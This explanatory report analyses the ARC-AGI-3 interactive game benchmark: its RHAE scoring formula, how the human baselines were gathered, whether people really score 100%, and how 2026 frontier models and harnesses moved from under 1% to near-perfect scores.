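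The designers also checked that players were unlikely to win by luck. The Foundation's software made random moves for up to a million steps, and every level after the tutorial had to remain unsolved. The software also mapped the situations a player could reach in a level and the moves that connected them. The designers used this map to estimate how often random play would win, and accepted a level only if the chance was at most 1 in 10,000. They exempted tutorial levels, such as the first level of ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries.

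A game that passes this check can still be vulnerable to systematic search. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries both tried as many different actions as they could, hoping to find a winning combination. The Foundation's main defence against this is to count moves, so a search that takes thousands of moves gets a very low score.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. That is more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The hidden games are also harder, and their rules overlap little with those of the public games. The Foundation designed the sets this way because models could prepare for ARC-AGI-2 by practising on similar puzzles. For the same reason, it never reports public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

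The Foundation wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning, not perception, but may not have fully succeeded. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games at launch, completed every level of all five, and people no longer finished in fewer moves. The comparison is imperfect because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, so their text versions are not exact copies. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones. Still, the result suggests that part of the original difficulty lay in making sense of the grid.

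### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". For each level, let h be the human baseline in moves and a the number of moves the model took. A level that the model completes earns

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and a level that it doesn't complete earns 0. Levels come in a fixed order, and later ones count for more. If a game has n levels and the model completes the first k, the game score is the smaller of two quantities:

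E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

The total score T is the plain average of E over all the games in the set.

The table works through an invented game. It has five levels to keep the arithmetic short.

| Level, also its weight | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
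| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. The other quantity in the formula is 10/15, or 66.7%, because the model completed levels 1 to 4. This is the most it could have scored without finishing the game, however quickly it played.

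The same play would score higher under other rules. Without the squaring, the model would score 7/15, or 46.7%. If only completion counted, it would score 66.7% with the level weights and 80% without them. The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit is too generous for a model that needs twice as many moves as a person. It gives the early levels little weight because they are easy and a player may get through them by chance.

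The Foundation has published two versions of the 1.15 limit. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio first and then limits the result to 1.15, which matches that maximum. Lehmann and colleagues do the same. With this method, a model reaches the limit once it uses about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

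The limit lets good play on some levels make up for weaker play on others. Suppose that another model finishes the invented game and earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels. It already has 11.5 points, so it needs only 3.5 more from level 5 to score 100% for the game. It can get them even if it takes 47 moves there, compared with a baseline of 40. A model can therefore score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, which is not quite how ARC Prize describes that score.

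The score also doesn't show how much a model outperforms people. Claude Opus 5, running in the software that Lehmann and colleagues built, completed all 183 public levels in 6,641 moves, 61% fewer than the total of the human baselines. GPT-5.6 Sol needed more moves than Opus 5, but both scored 100%.

To save money, the Foundation also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. In the invented game, the model would have to finish level 2 within 60 moves. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a solution that slow would earn at most 4% for the level. But a stopped model also can't try the later levels. A model that needed 61 moves to understand level 2 might have gone on to play levels 3 to 5 efficiently, and those levels carry 12 of the 15 points.

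### Where the human baseline comes from

During the 2025 preview, the Foundation collected moves from people who played online. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that some of them might have played anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded run might not have been their first attempt. For the final test, the Foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any special skill.

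The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The Foundation's post on the human data gives 458 participants and does not explain the difference. Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Participants earned $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. After 20 minutes on a game, the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 minutes they had to stop.

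Few people used all that time, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Unsuccessful attempts were shorter than successful ones, with medians of 5.9 and 8.1 minutes, so many people gave up long before their time ran out. The Foundation excluded the sessions of a small group who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones to try more of the easy ones. It attributed this behavior to a misunderstanding of the bonus. But leaving a difficult game early made sense for anyone who mainly wanted more $5 payments.

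The Foundation ranks everyone who completed a level from fewest moves to most and uses the middle person's move count as the baseline. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. With four or five people, the baseline is therefore the third person's count.

The scoring rule was stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a baseline set by the second-best of ten players and a maximum level score of 100%. ARC Prize (2026) had already added the squaring and the level weights to its software on 9 March, about two weeks before the launch. It switched the baseline to the median player and raised the limit to 115% on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

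The Foundation gave a reason for each change. In at least one level, a player had to choose early without knowing which option was better, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by the second-best player partly measured luck. Under the old 100% limit, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100% for the game.

Changing the baseline can make a large difference to the score on a single level. If five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 38 and 55 moves, the old baseline is 24 and the new one is 30. A model that took 30 moves would score 64% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. Overall, though, ARC Prize found that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI. Models at the time were completing so few levels that a more generous baseline could hardly help them.

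### Do people really score 100%?

In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2026) wrote, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The AI figure is an RHAE score, which depends on how many levels a model completed and how efficiently it played. Nobody scored 100% across the whole test, since each person played only a small part of it.

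The Foundation later published individual human results for the public games. The table shows six of the 25 games.

| Game | Recorded plays | Plays that finished the game |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across all 25 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The average of the games' individual success rates is slightly higher, at 45%, because lp85 has far more plays than the other games and lowers the overall figure. Only six games were finished by more than half of their players.

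These percentages are not RHAE scores either, because a player who misses the last level still gets credit for the earlier ones. In bp35, for example, two people finished all nine levels and another four completed eight. A fairer comparison would put every human play through the formula used for models. For five of the games, the Foundation's table lists how many levels each of the ten players completed, which is enough to calculate the highest score each could have earned. These maximum scores average 67%, assuming everyone played as efficiently as the formula rewards. These five games were also easier than most, with a success rate of 56%.

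The real average for those players must be lower, because up to half of the people who complete a level use more moves than the baseline. In the later study by Liu and colleagues, participants averaged about 950 moves per completed game. The official baselines for the public games add up to about 17,000 moves, or 680 per game, so the participants used roughly 40% more. A player who did so on every level would score 51%. The comparison is only approximate, because the mix of games was uneven, participants had up to an hour per game, and the researchers had told them that detailed commentary mattered more than speed.

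The official scores come from the hidden games, which the Foundation describes as significantly harder than the public ones, for people as well as for AI. It has not published success rates for the hidden games, so it is hard to say how well people would do on them. The public results probably understate what people can do when they are determined to finish, since many gave up after a few minutes and nobody had more than half an hour. But those results also leave out people who gave up almost at once, because the Foundation did not count plays of 30 moves or fewer as attempts.

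In *momom2's shortform*, the online commenter momom2 calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation adjusted its analysis until it got the result it wanted. In momom2's view, the scoring guarantees a high human score, harshly penalizes anything below it, and is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches the best people. The last point is overstated, because the baseline is now a median and a model that takes 10% more moves than the baseline still earns 83% for the level, while one that takes 50% more earns 44%. The charge of p-hacking also seems too strong, since the Foundation openly set out to find games that people could solve and published the rule it used.

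But momom2 is right that the Foundation should have reported how the average person scores, especially given its selection rule. If only one person in ten could solve a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers solved it. Some of the accepted games may therefore be too hard for nearly everyone. With 414 candidates, the Foundation had many chances to accept such games.

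Leaving out the people who failed also affects the baseline. Those who complete a late level have already passed every earlier one, so they are probably better players than the whole group. There may also be very few of them. Only two people finished sp80, so under the Foundation's rule the baseline for its last level, which carries the most weight in the game, is the slower player's move count.

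For another benchmark, AI GameStore, *VISTA* (2026) compares models with the median score of everyone who played a game. A human reference of this kind would be much lower on ARC-AGI-3. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player did not complete the game.

The ARC Prize Foundation defends its claim as one about whether people can solve the games at all. In April it restated the claim, saying that at least two out of about ten members of the public had beaten each game, and typically five or more had. Of the 25 games in the public set, 16 were finished by five or more people. The Foundation says an outside panel also reviews its policy and scoring method, though not each result. The panel includes Melanie Mitchell, who led the research on shortcuts in ConceptARC, and Todd Gureckis, one of the researchers behind the large study of people on ARC-AGI-1.

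Two successes are enough to show that the games can be solved without special preparation, because the people who succeeded had no tools or training on the games and had never seen the game before. If a model fails at nearly every game in the set, it lacks something that at least some ordinary people have. The Foundation also has good reason to count moves as well as completed levels because, as ARC Prize argued in September, a score based on completion alone could not show how much experience a model needed to solve a game.

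At launch, the choice of human reference made little difference to the conclusion, because the best model scored only 0.5%. Even if the average person would have scored just 40%, that is still 80 times as high. The choice matters much more for a model that scores 60% or 70%, which falls short of the Foundation's 100% mark but may already play better than the average person tested at the centre.

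## How did models go from under 1% to the human baseline in six months?

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in late March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on it, The Decoder reported. On 3 September, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level. Part of that jump came from a new harness, but models also improved greatly in the old one. Recordings of their play suggest that models got better at learning a game's rules. Those tested in spring often noticed what an action did but failed to work out the rules, while Astra wrote the rules down in a compact form and planned with them.

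### The scores from March to December

The Foundation now tests models in two harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, which the Foundation introduced with Astra's results, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table gives each model's best score on the semi-private games. The last three rows come from Faisal's account of the results the Foundation released on 4 December.

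| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All frontier models at launch | under 1% | — |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | — |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |
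| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.43% to 62.7% in about four months, so the new harness can't explain all of the improvement. But models have come close to 100% only with the Provider Adapter. The best Standard score in December was 81.2%, and it came from Anthropic's model, not OpenAI's.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. GPT-6 Astra's Standard score ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off.

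The July result was hard to interpret at the time because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 times as high as GPT-5.5 had in May, but far below the 100% that the Foundation uses as its human baseline. The newsletter writer Alberto called the score "scandalously bad and scandalously good" in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

### Three kinds of error in the spring

After testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the Foundation reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games, along with the models' written reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare each run with it, and then checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of error.

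The most common failure was noticing what an action did but not how it helped to solve the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a small target picture. Opus had noticed by its fourth step that one action rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never worked out how to use the two together to copy the target, and it scored 0% on the game. In cn04, Opus found the correct way to rotate and place a shape, but then tried to make whole shapes overlap and followed a progress bar that didn't exist.

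Both models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. In ls20, the player has to work out combinations of keys. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on this game too, after deciding that it might be Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning: "The central object might be the ball."

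Such comparisons can save a lot of exploration, and Liu and colleagues found that people make them too. But the models went wrong by basing a whole theory of the game on a slight visual resemblance and then using their moves to follow that theory.

In the third kind of error, a model won a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleported the active character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level could be won with the wrong theory. On the second level, Opus extended the theory into a rule that clicking a target would fill it, and it never recovered. It scored only 2.04% on the game because the first level carries so little weight.

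The Foundation puts a run of ar25 in the same category, although the run fits less well because Opus lost track of a correct idea rather than winning by accident. Opus correctly understood the first level, in which objects move as mirror images of each other. On the second level, it discovered that the mirror line could be moved, but only at step 227, and it then began inventing rules about punching holes.

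The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, which made it more likely to mention the right one, but it often didn't commit to it. In ar25, for example, it named the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize describes both failures as problems with compression, or reducing many observations to a few rules.

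The Foundation gave no count for each kind of error, so this analysis is better evidence that the errors occurred than of how often they did. The comparison between the models is also slightly uneven. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so the Foundation analysed separate runs in which it pushed the model to describe its thinking.

The Decoder suggested that the findings would strengthen the case of critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. The findings fit that view, but the weaknesses did not last long. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six levels of cd82, the game in which Opus 4.7 had failed to connect the bucket with the paint. OpenAI got this result in its own harness and noted that no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

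### Opus 5 and the question of practice

Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was the first Standard-harness score well above 10% on the Foundation's list. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. The article also gives about 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models but treats GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as the previous record, so the 20% may not have been an official result.

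The Foundation attributed the gain to stronger reasoning. It had seen a new behavior in Opus 5, which translated a game into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. In a game like ar25, if an object is in column x and the mirror line is in column m, the reflection appears in column 2m − x. If the object is in column 10 and the reflection needs to be in column 30, the player can calculate that the line belongs in column 20 instead of trying one position after another.

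Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained Opus 5 for this sort of game. It was the first Opus model developed after the format became public, and Anthropic didn't explain the improvement. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought training on similar games would likely produce this pattern.

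Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being much worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones. So Opus 5 probably improved at unfamiliar games in general, and probably improved more at games that look like ARC-AGI-3. It is also unclear how much of the improvement in Astra and every later model is general, because their developers also knew the format.

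### How Astra took notes

GPT-6 Astra's notes are the clearest sign of what had changed since the spring. A model in the Standard harness loses whatever it does not write down, so short, exact notes help. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. These examples, from ARC Prize's analysis, come from s5i5, where the player turns and resizes coloured mechanisms, and wa30, where the player moves around and carries things. The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 stand for colours.

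| Astra's note | Game | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1… | s5i5 | The level, the current rotation and the length of each mechanism |
| 9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11) | s5i5 | Where to click for each operation |
| extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1 | s5i5 | A plan of three changes, in order |
| Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west | wa30 | The turn, and the player's position, load and direction |

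The three s5i5 notes cover the present situation, the available controls and the next steps, which is most of what a player needs to act. In May, Opus 4.7 had identified two controls in cd82 but had no plan that used both. Astra's plan for s5i5 lengthens the colour-8 mechanism, a change it has to reverse two steps later. A player who looked only for immediate progress would have little reason to make that change.

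The Foundation had seen other models take similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. It calls them a symbolic world model, meaning a description of the game's objects and rules that the player can use to predict what will happen. The notes show how Astra represented the games, but the Foundation did not test Astra without the shorthand, so it is unclear how much the shorthand added to its score. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also keeps hidden reasoning that outsiders can't read, and it may do much of its problem-solving there.

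The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) welcomed the finding in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But Marcus said the key question is how robust this ability is, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### One game, from maze to patrols

The Foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside research partner's harness that lets the model write and run its own programs. Astra built tools for each game, including programs that read the board, simulate the rules and search for a solution. On tu93, for example, it expanded its model of the game as new rules appeared.

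The game looks like a maze, so Astra began by writing a navigation program called maze_solver.py. Navigating a plain maze is a routine problem. Once the program has a map of the open cells, it can search for the shortest route to the exit without making any moves in the game.

The game also has guards, and the shortest route may lead straight into one, so a route-finder alone isn't enough. Astra wrote a second program, combat_solver.py, with rules for combat, and then a third, patrol_solver.py, for moving patrols. Moving patrols make planning harder because a cell that is safe on one turn may be dangerous on the next. Programs usually handle this by searching over pairs of position and time, so that the same corridor on turn 4 and on turn 5 counts as two different situations.

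Astra's fourth program, sync_state.py, compared its model's predictions with what happened in the game. Opus 4.7 had no such check in ka59, where it won a level with a false theory and then relied on that theory. If a program predicts that a click will teleport a character but the click pushes it instead, the mismatch reveals the mistake even if the player wins the level.

As the Foundation points out, people in its tests could not run code or use a scratch pad, so the PRO-LONG runs measure the model and its tools together. Before Astra, outside developers had spent months building harnesses that test a written model of the game, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several examples. Retrodict must show that a proposed rule reproduces everything recorded so far before it may use a move on that rule. In OPINE-World, one agent plays while a second rewrites a simulation of the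 game and looks for errors in it. By 19 July, Retrodict had reached 99.9%, but only on the easier public games.

### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. At that average, it would finish a level with a 40-move baseline in about 19 moves.

Before the launch, the designers thought action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI even after models learned to finish the games, because a model might need much more exploration than a person. ARC Prize says this is still true of brute-force methods. But frontier models make almost no progress until they understand how a game works, and then they usually play about as efficiently as people.

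Opus 5's results fit this pattern, since it played four of its five newly solved games at or above human level. If the pattern holds generally, a middling score such as 30% probably means that the model mastered some games and failed at others, not that it played all of them inefficiently. Action efficiency would then add less information than the designers had hoped, because models would differ mostly in how many games they solve.

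The comparison with people has some limits. The baseline is a median, so a model can beat it without beating the best players. The Foundation paid its testers for finishing games, not for saving moves, and some of them could surely have used fewer. They also had little reason to think for long before pressing a key, since their time was limited and trying something was quick, whereas a model can reason at length without lowering its score.

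But the Foundation's own designers chose this comparison, partly because they expected AI to do badly on it. A lead of around 50% is also too large to explain by a few careless key presses. At least in games of this kind, Astra needed less experience than a typical successful player to learn how the game worked and win.

### Small systems that run offline

The 2026 competition was different because entrants had to work offline, without the large commercial models. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, ahead of Yi-Chia Chen, who won the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

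Tufa Labs had already won a prize for the best open-source entry up to 30 June with a system called The Duck. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, it uses Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and treats each game as a programming problem. The software puts the state of the game into Python variables. The model writes code, runs it, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats. It can choose to view the board as a picture, as raw text or in close-up.

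The Duck deletes its oldest messages so that it can keep playing without filling its context window, and keeps only its instructions and the recent history. The team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise. They credited their progress to better base models and the use of images. Their earlier agent, Stochastic Goose, had won the 2025 preview competition with a different method, a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen.

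The runners-up in June used a simpler method. Both showed pictures of the board to Gemma 4, Google's open model with 31 billion parameters. In the second-placed system, Reki, the model reports what has changed, gives a short plan and chooses its next one to four actions. About every ten steps, it also updates a written summary of what it has learned. Separate code detects when clicking on a certain type of object never has an effect and stops the system from clicking on that type again for the rest of the level. The third-placed system, forge, could generate several possible actions and have a judge choose among them, but its best run had all such extras turned off.

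A later system, by Frieder, keeps more explicit records. The agent guesses a rule, tests it with a short batch of moves and writes the outcome to a file, which remains available after the model's working text fills up and restarts. The files contain confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Without a record of rejected guesses, a model with a short memory might keep testing the same wrong idea, much as GPT-5.5, when playing ar25, kept returning to ideas from other games.

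Frieder's system doesn't train its model on the test games, so it learns within a game only through these files and the text the model is reading. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This score isn't directly comparable with the winner's 72.56%, which comes from the final ranking.

These results show that a model doesn't need to be very large to learn an unfamiliar game. A small open model in purpose-built software now scores about as high as GPT-6.2 Astra does in the Standard harness, although the two were tested on different hidden games. However, the entrants knew the format and could prepare for it. For example, one of Frieder's submissions switched after six hours to a version of the model already improved with reinforcement learning.

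### Fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format

When ARC Prize announced Astra's results, it also named the main limits of its test: deterministic rules, closed-ended goals and a tightly restricted format.

Deterministic rules make it much easier to learn from mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues describe each game as a kind of Moore machine, a device that is always in one of a definite set of states. The current state determines what the player sees, and the state and the player's action together determine the next state. If a model predicts that a wall will stop a piece and the piece passes through, chance can't be the reason, so either the rule is wrong or the model has missed something about the state. In a game with dice, or in a business where customers change their minds, a similar surprise might be due to chance, and the player would need many trials to find out whether the rule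 was wrong.

A definite goal helps for a similar reason. A player has to discover what counts as winning, but each level ends in a clear win, which confirms at least part of the guess. Many real tasks never provide such a signal. The Foundation made a related point in December, when it compared ARC-AGI-3 with the year's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As Faisal reports, it said that AI could now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had formalised them. In the Foundation's view, the games and the mathematics both involved setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

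The format also limits how much a player has to infer. Liu and colleagues found that players can work out many of the rules from small, visible changes on the screen, and that both people and models guessed some rules before seeing them in action. The researchers suggest that future games could include rules that contradict what players expect and require longer plans in which one step depends on several earlier ones. The games could also be too large to simulate exactly, which works well on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so a player would have to decide which details to ignore.

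## How much of the gap came from the test set-up?

The ARC-AGI-3 format also limits what a model can remember from one move to the next. For the best models of late 2026, that limit accounted for nearly all of the gap between their Standard harness scores and 100%. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it accounted for less than a third of the gap.

### What a model keeps between moves

Suppose a model is playing a game with a switch, a door and a crate. The door opens when the model steps onto the switch and closes when it steps off. In its private reasoning, the model considers whether the door is on a short timer or needs a weight on the switch, and plans to test this by pushing the crate onto the switch. Its reply contains only the note "switch opens door" and a move to the left, towards the crate. The table shows what the model can use from then on.

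| Information | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| The current board | Available | Available |
| Recent boards and moves | Available | Available |
| The note "switch opens door" | Available | Available |
| The two explanations and the plan for the crate | Lost | Available |
| The early part of a long game | Lost, except for notes the model keeps repeating | Available in condensed form |

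In the Standard harness, the model's input shows that it moved left but not why. It has to reason about the timer and the weight again, and it may reach a different plan. OpenAI saw this problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent a long time on each move because it had to interpret the game again.

The version of the harness that OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 boards fit. The human baselines average about 680 moves per public game. A model that matched them would finish with less than a tenth of the game in its history, and it would have lost any rule it noted early on unless it had repeated the note.

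The Provider Adapter reduces both losses by keeping the hidden reasoning and condensing old history instead of deleting it (compaction).

A model in the Standard harness could keep its reasoning available on later turns by writing it all out in its reply. The original prompt, printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, told models that their "entire reply will be carried to the next turn". But a model that normally retains its private reasoning does not usually copy it out, so it must first infer that this test is different. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry context forward. Standard scores before and after the change therefore come from slightly different tests.

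### Two settings, three times the score

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Higher scores usually take more computation, but the model needed less because it no longer had to rediscover the game on every move. OpenAI did not design either setting for these games, and it uses both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

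How much of Sol's deficit the two settings explain depends on which human score Sol is compared with. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The settings closed 72% of the gap to that average, but 29% of the gap to the Foundation's 100% mark.

The experiment has some weaknesses. A company tested its own product on games that anyone can see. It also reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

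Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable to the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored, though The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares them. Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at its High reasoning setting, while Sol ran at its maximum.

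The result also complicates the Foundation's analysis of the errors that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made in the spring. A player who can't remember rejecting an idea is likely to consider it again, so forgetting may partly explain why GPT-5.5 kept returning to Tetris and Frogger. But OpenAI tested this explanation on a newer model, and forgetting doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.7 held on to wrong theories.

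### The same models in both harnesses

The Foundation's own tests have since confirmed that memory makes a large difference on hidden games. The table's last column gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that the model closed once it had its maker's memory features. The first row is OpenAI's experiment on the public games. The other rows cover the semi-private games and come from ARC Prize, Faisal and the Foundation's results list.

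| Model | Official or Standard harness | With the maker's memory features | Missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 88% |

ARC Prize doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's higher score, but it was presumably the Provider Adapter, since the model scored only 81.2% with the Standard harness.

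Better memory could therefore bring a model close to 100% only if the model was good enough at working out the games. With much the same features, Sol still missed most of the available points in July, while Astra missed almost none in September.

The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the Standard harness, but with the memory features, both Astra models score higher than it does. Fable 5.2 may be better at deciding what to write down, or OpenAI's software for managing memory may be better than Anthropic's. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

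Comparisons across harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about eight times Sol's score rather than thirteen.

Astra's results with its reasoning turned off are more puzzling. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2%, twice the 17.5% it scored at the low reasoning setting. This may be because a model that can't reason in private has to do its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning still off, Astra scored 96.7%. That run should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from how the adapter handles the game's history. These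 are single runs, and the Foundation did not design them to separate the two effects.

ARC Prize also found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. Across all runs, those with the adapter were about 3.7 times as fast.

### Harnesses that turn a game into a program

Outside developers gave models tools as well as memory. Many had the model write the rules of the game as a computer program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness of this kind, called Schema, and compared its method to a physicist's in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes a function that takes the current board and an action and returns the next board. It then checks the function's predictions against the real boards from the moves played so far.

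In the game with the door, a program with a timer and one with a weight rule would both reproduce the first few moves. If the model then pushes the crate onto the switch and the door stays open, the timer program's prediction is wrong and the model has to correct that program.

A program that passes the test can stand in for the game during planning. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schema searches breadth-first: it tries every single move inside the program, then every sequence of two moves, and so on until one wins. The official score counts only moves in the real game, so these trials don't affect it. A person can also plan ahead before making a move, but can't check thousands of sequences without a mistake.

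Fox and colleagues' own harness, PRO-LONG, prescribes much less. Astra used this harness when it wrote its programs for tu93. PRO-LONG records every board, every move and the model's stated plan in one log file, which the model searches with code, for example to find all the moves after which the score changed. The model can also choose to write a simulator. On a late level of s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed the recorded moves through its own version of the game, and used the mismatches to revise a rule.

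PRO-LONG provides some of the best-controlled evidence about harnesses because it compares the same coding agent with and without the log. Across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the log raised scores on the public games by 18 percentage points on average. The agent without the log could already run code and write its own notes, so the gain came from having a complete record instead of a selective one. The gain was clearest in games where the current board doesn't reveal how the game works. Adding special tools for taking notes helped little.

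With PRO-LONG and a limit of 500 moves per game, Fox and colleagues got 41.2% from GPT-5.5 and 42.4% from Opus 4.6. The same models had scored 0.43% and 0.50% on the semi-private games in the Foundation's minimal set-up. The games were different, and the models had code as well as memory with PRO-LONG. But the difference in scores is so large that we can't conclude from the earlier ones that these models were unable to learn such games.

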